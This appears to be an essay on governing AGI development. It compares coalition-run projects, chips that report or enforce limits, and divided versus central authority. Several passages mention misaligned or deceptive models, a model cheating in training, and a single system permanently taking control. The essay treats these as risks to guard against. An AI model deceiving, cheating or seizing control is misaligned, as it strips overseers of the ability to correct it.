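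Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Someone must decide what the AI should do when its instructions are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If AI then improved very quickly, the board would control systems that could disarm every other power. This outcome would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the improvement lasted and how little the project needed from outsiders.

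The note therefore proposes that a coalition of democratic governments run the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary. The countries that set up Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, in 1964 similarly started with interim rules and negotiated permanent ones later. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its population to win control. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises about their independence. Otherwise, they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

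MacAskill's proposal in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* has similar aims. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, but also to prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. An expiry date would help only if the members could still enforce it. If the project's AI had taken over their armed forces by then, the board could ignore the date.

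A coalition also protects better against a dictator than against misalignment. Five governments may watch each other closely and still rely on the same faulty model. They could reduce that danger by paying a separate team to build a different model and use it to check the main one. Doing so would sacrifice some of the savings that made a single project attractive and give thieves another model to steal.

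### Chips that enforce a balance of power

Rivals could instead keep their own projects and build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, considers AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done or block forbidden work. Some uses of these chips are "balance of power guarantees", which would keep any state from getting too far ahead in AI. States could limit the size of training runs, share their leading models, or give each other the power to switch off AI chips. A state that was behind could use the power to switch off chips to make the leader slow down or share.

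The paper also describes a weaker promise, in which a leading state agrees not to use AI to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or threaten their independence. Leading states would prefer this because they could keep their advantage. Lagging states would have reason to refuse, since they might be too weak to bargain by the time the leader found an unforeseen way around a deterrent.

Changing the rules on such chips would require digital signatures. In the basic design, every state in a small group of major states must sign each update. This protects each state from the others, but it also means that the state least worried about a danger can block action on it. Suppose that five states must approve an urgent safety rule and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing. The rule would have a 33 percent chance of passing. If four signatures were enough, the chance would rise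 to 74 percent, but four states could then combine to restrict the fifth.

Each update would last for a limited time, perhaps three months, and the chip would stop working unless it received another. A deadlock over the next update would then halt AI research, which is useful if the research is the danger, but it could also disable hospitals and power stations that depend on the same chips. The design therefore lets a majority extend the existing rules, so a deadlock would usually preserve them, including any mistakes they contain. Aarne and Petrie suggest treating research chips differently from those that run existing services, so that a disagreement could stop research without shutting down the services.

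They also consider letting rules change only in the direction of greater freedom. Chip owners would then never have to fear harsher rules, but governments could not tighten a limit after discovering a new danger. This would suit a world that started with very strict rules and relaxed them as it learned which uses were safe, but it would be a poor choice for one that started with lax rules.

Rules that nobody can quickly abandon create a further risk. If one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips, its rivals' chips stay restricted, and it can refuse to sign the update that would release them. If chips only report what they have done, each state is free to respond as soon as it detects cheating. In a simple model of such an agreement, a state values winning the race at 1.5 times the benefit of cooperation and sees a 10 percent chance that racing ends in catastrophe. It gains by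 cheating only if it would then have at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If it valued winning at twice the benefit of cooperation, a 56 percent chance would be enough. Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably be more stable because it gives a cheater less time to build a lead. But if a reporting agreement failed, every state would have unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

Such chips could make some warnings more believable. If a government announces that its model has tried to cheat in training, rivals may suspect a trick to make them slow down. A record from trusted hardware could show that the incident was real. The chips could also enforce a minimum amount of computation for supervising models.

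The states could not tell whether the supervision was any good. If they also shared the leading model, this would equalise power but give them all the same faults. It would be safer for rivals to keep building different models.

| Design | Who can change it | Who can detect an error | What happens if its AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Western projects | Each developer, within the law | Staff, competitors and outside researchers | Others can warn the public but may be unable to stop it |
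| One Western project | Its board and the governments behind it | Its staff and any reviewers it admits | There may be no other Western model to compare it with or replace it |
| Chips that report | Each state, by leaving the agreement | States that receive the reports | Other states can respond at once, but one response is to race |
| Chips that enforce | All the approving states together | The same states, if the required tests work | The chips block it only if existing rules cover the fault |

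### Whether divided power corrects mistakes better

Divided power also has a serious weakness, because people who notice a mistake may be unable to stop it. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against central control, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. If four companies discover that a training method produces deceptive models, they can abandon it and publish their evidence, but a fifth company can keep using it.

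Having more independent developers raises both the chance of an accident and the chance that someone notices a fault. Suppose five independent groups each have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden fault in a common training method within a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 83 percent. But in the earlier example, ten developers were far more likely than one to cause a disaster. Real companies use similar methods and hire from each other, so both effects are probably smaller than these figures suggest.

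Which effect matters more depends on whether people can recover from the mistake. If a faulty model gives bad medical advice, competing developers and critics are likely to expose it, and its users can switch to another. If a single misaligned system could permanently take control, someone would need the power to stop it before it was built. Bostrom's argument for central authority is strongest in the second case, but it supports a narrower authority than a singleton. He defends powers to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and to prevent the worst failures of cooperation, and those powers need not extend to other matters.

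Governments could give one body the power to halt dangerous projects without letting it build AI. Several developers would continue with projects below the danger limit, so people could still compare their models. The body would have no model of its own to defend, and a court or another independent panel could review its orders. It might still halt a project by mistake, but restarting a project is usually easier than undoing a loss of control.

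Such a body would still need inspectors everywhere and enough force to make a powerful state obey. A future leader could use both for other purposes. If its enforcers were people, some of them might refuse to go along. If they were AI systems, the governments that created the body would need to confirm by testing, while those governments could still disobey it, that the systems would accept an order to stand down.
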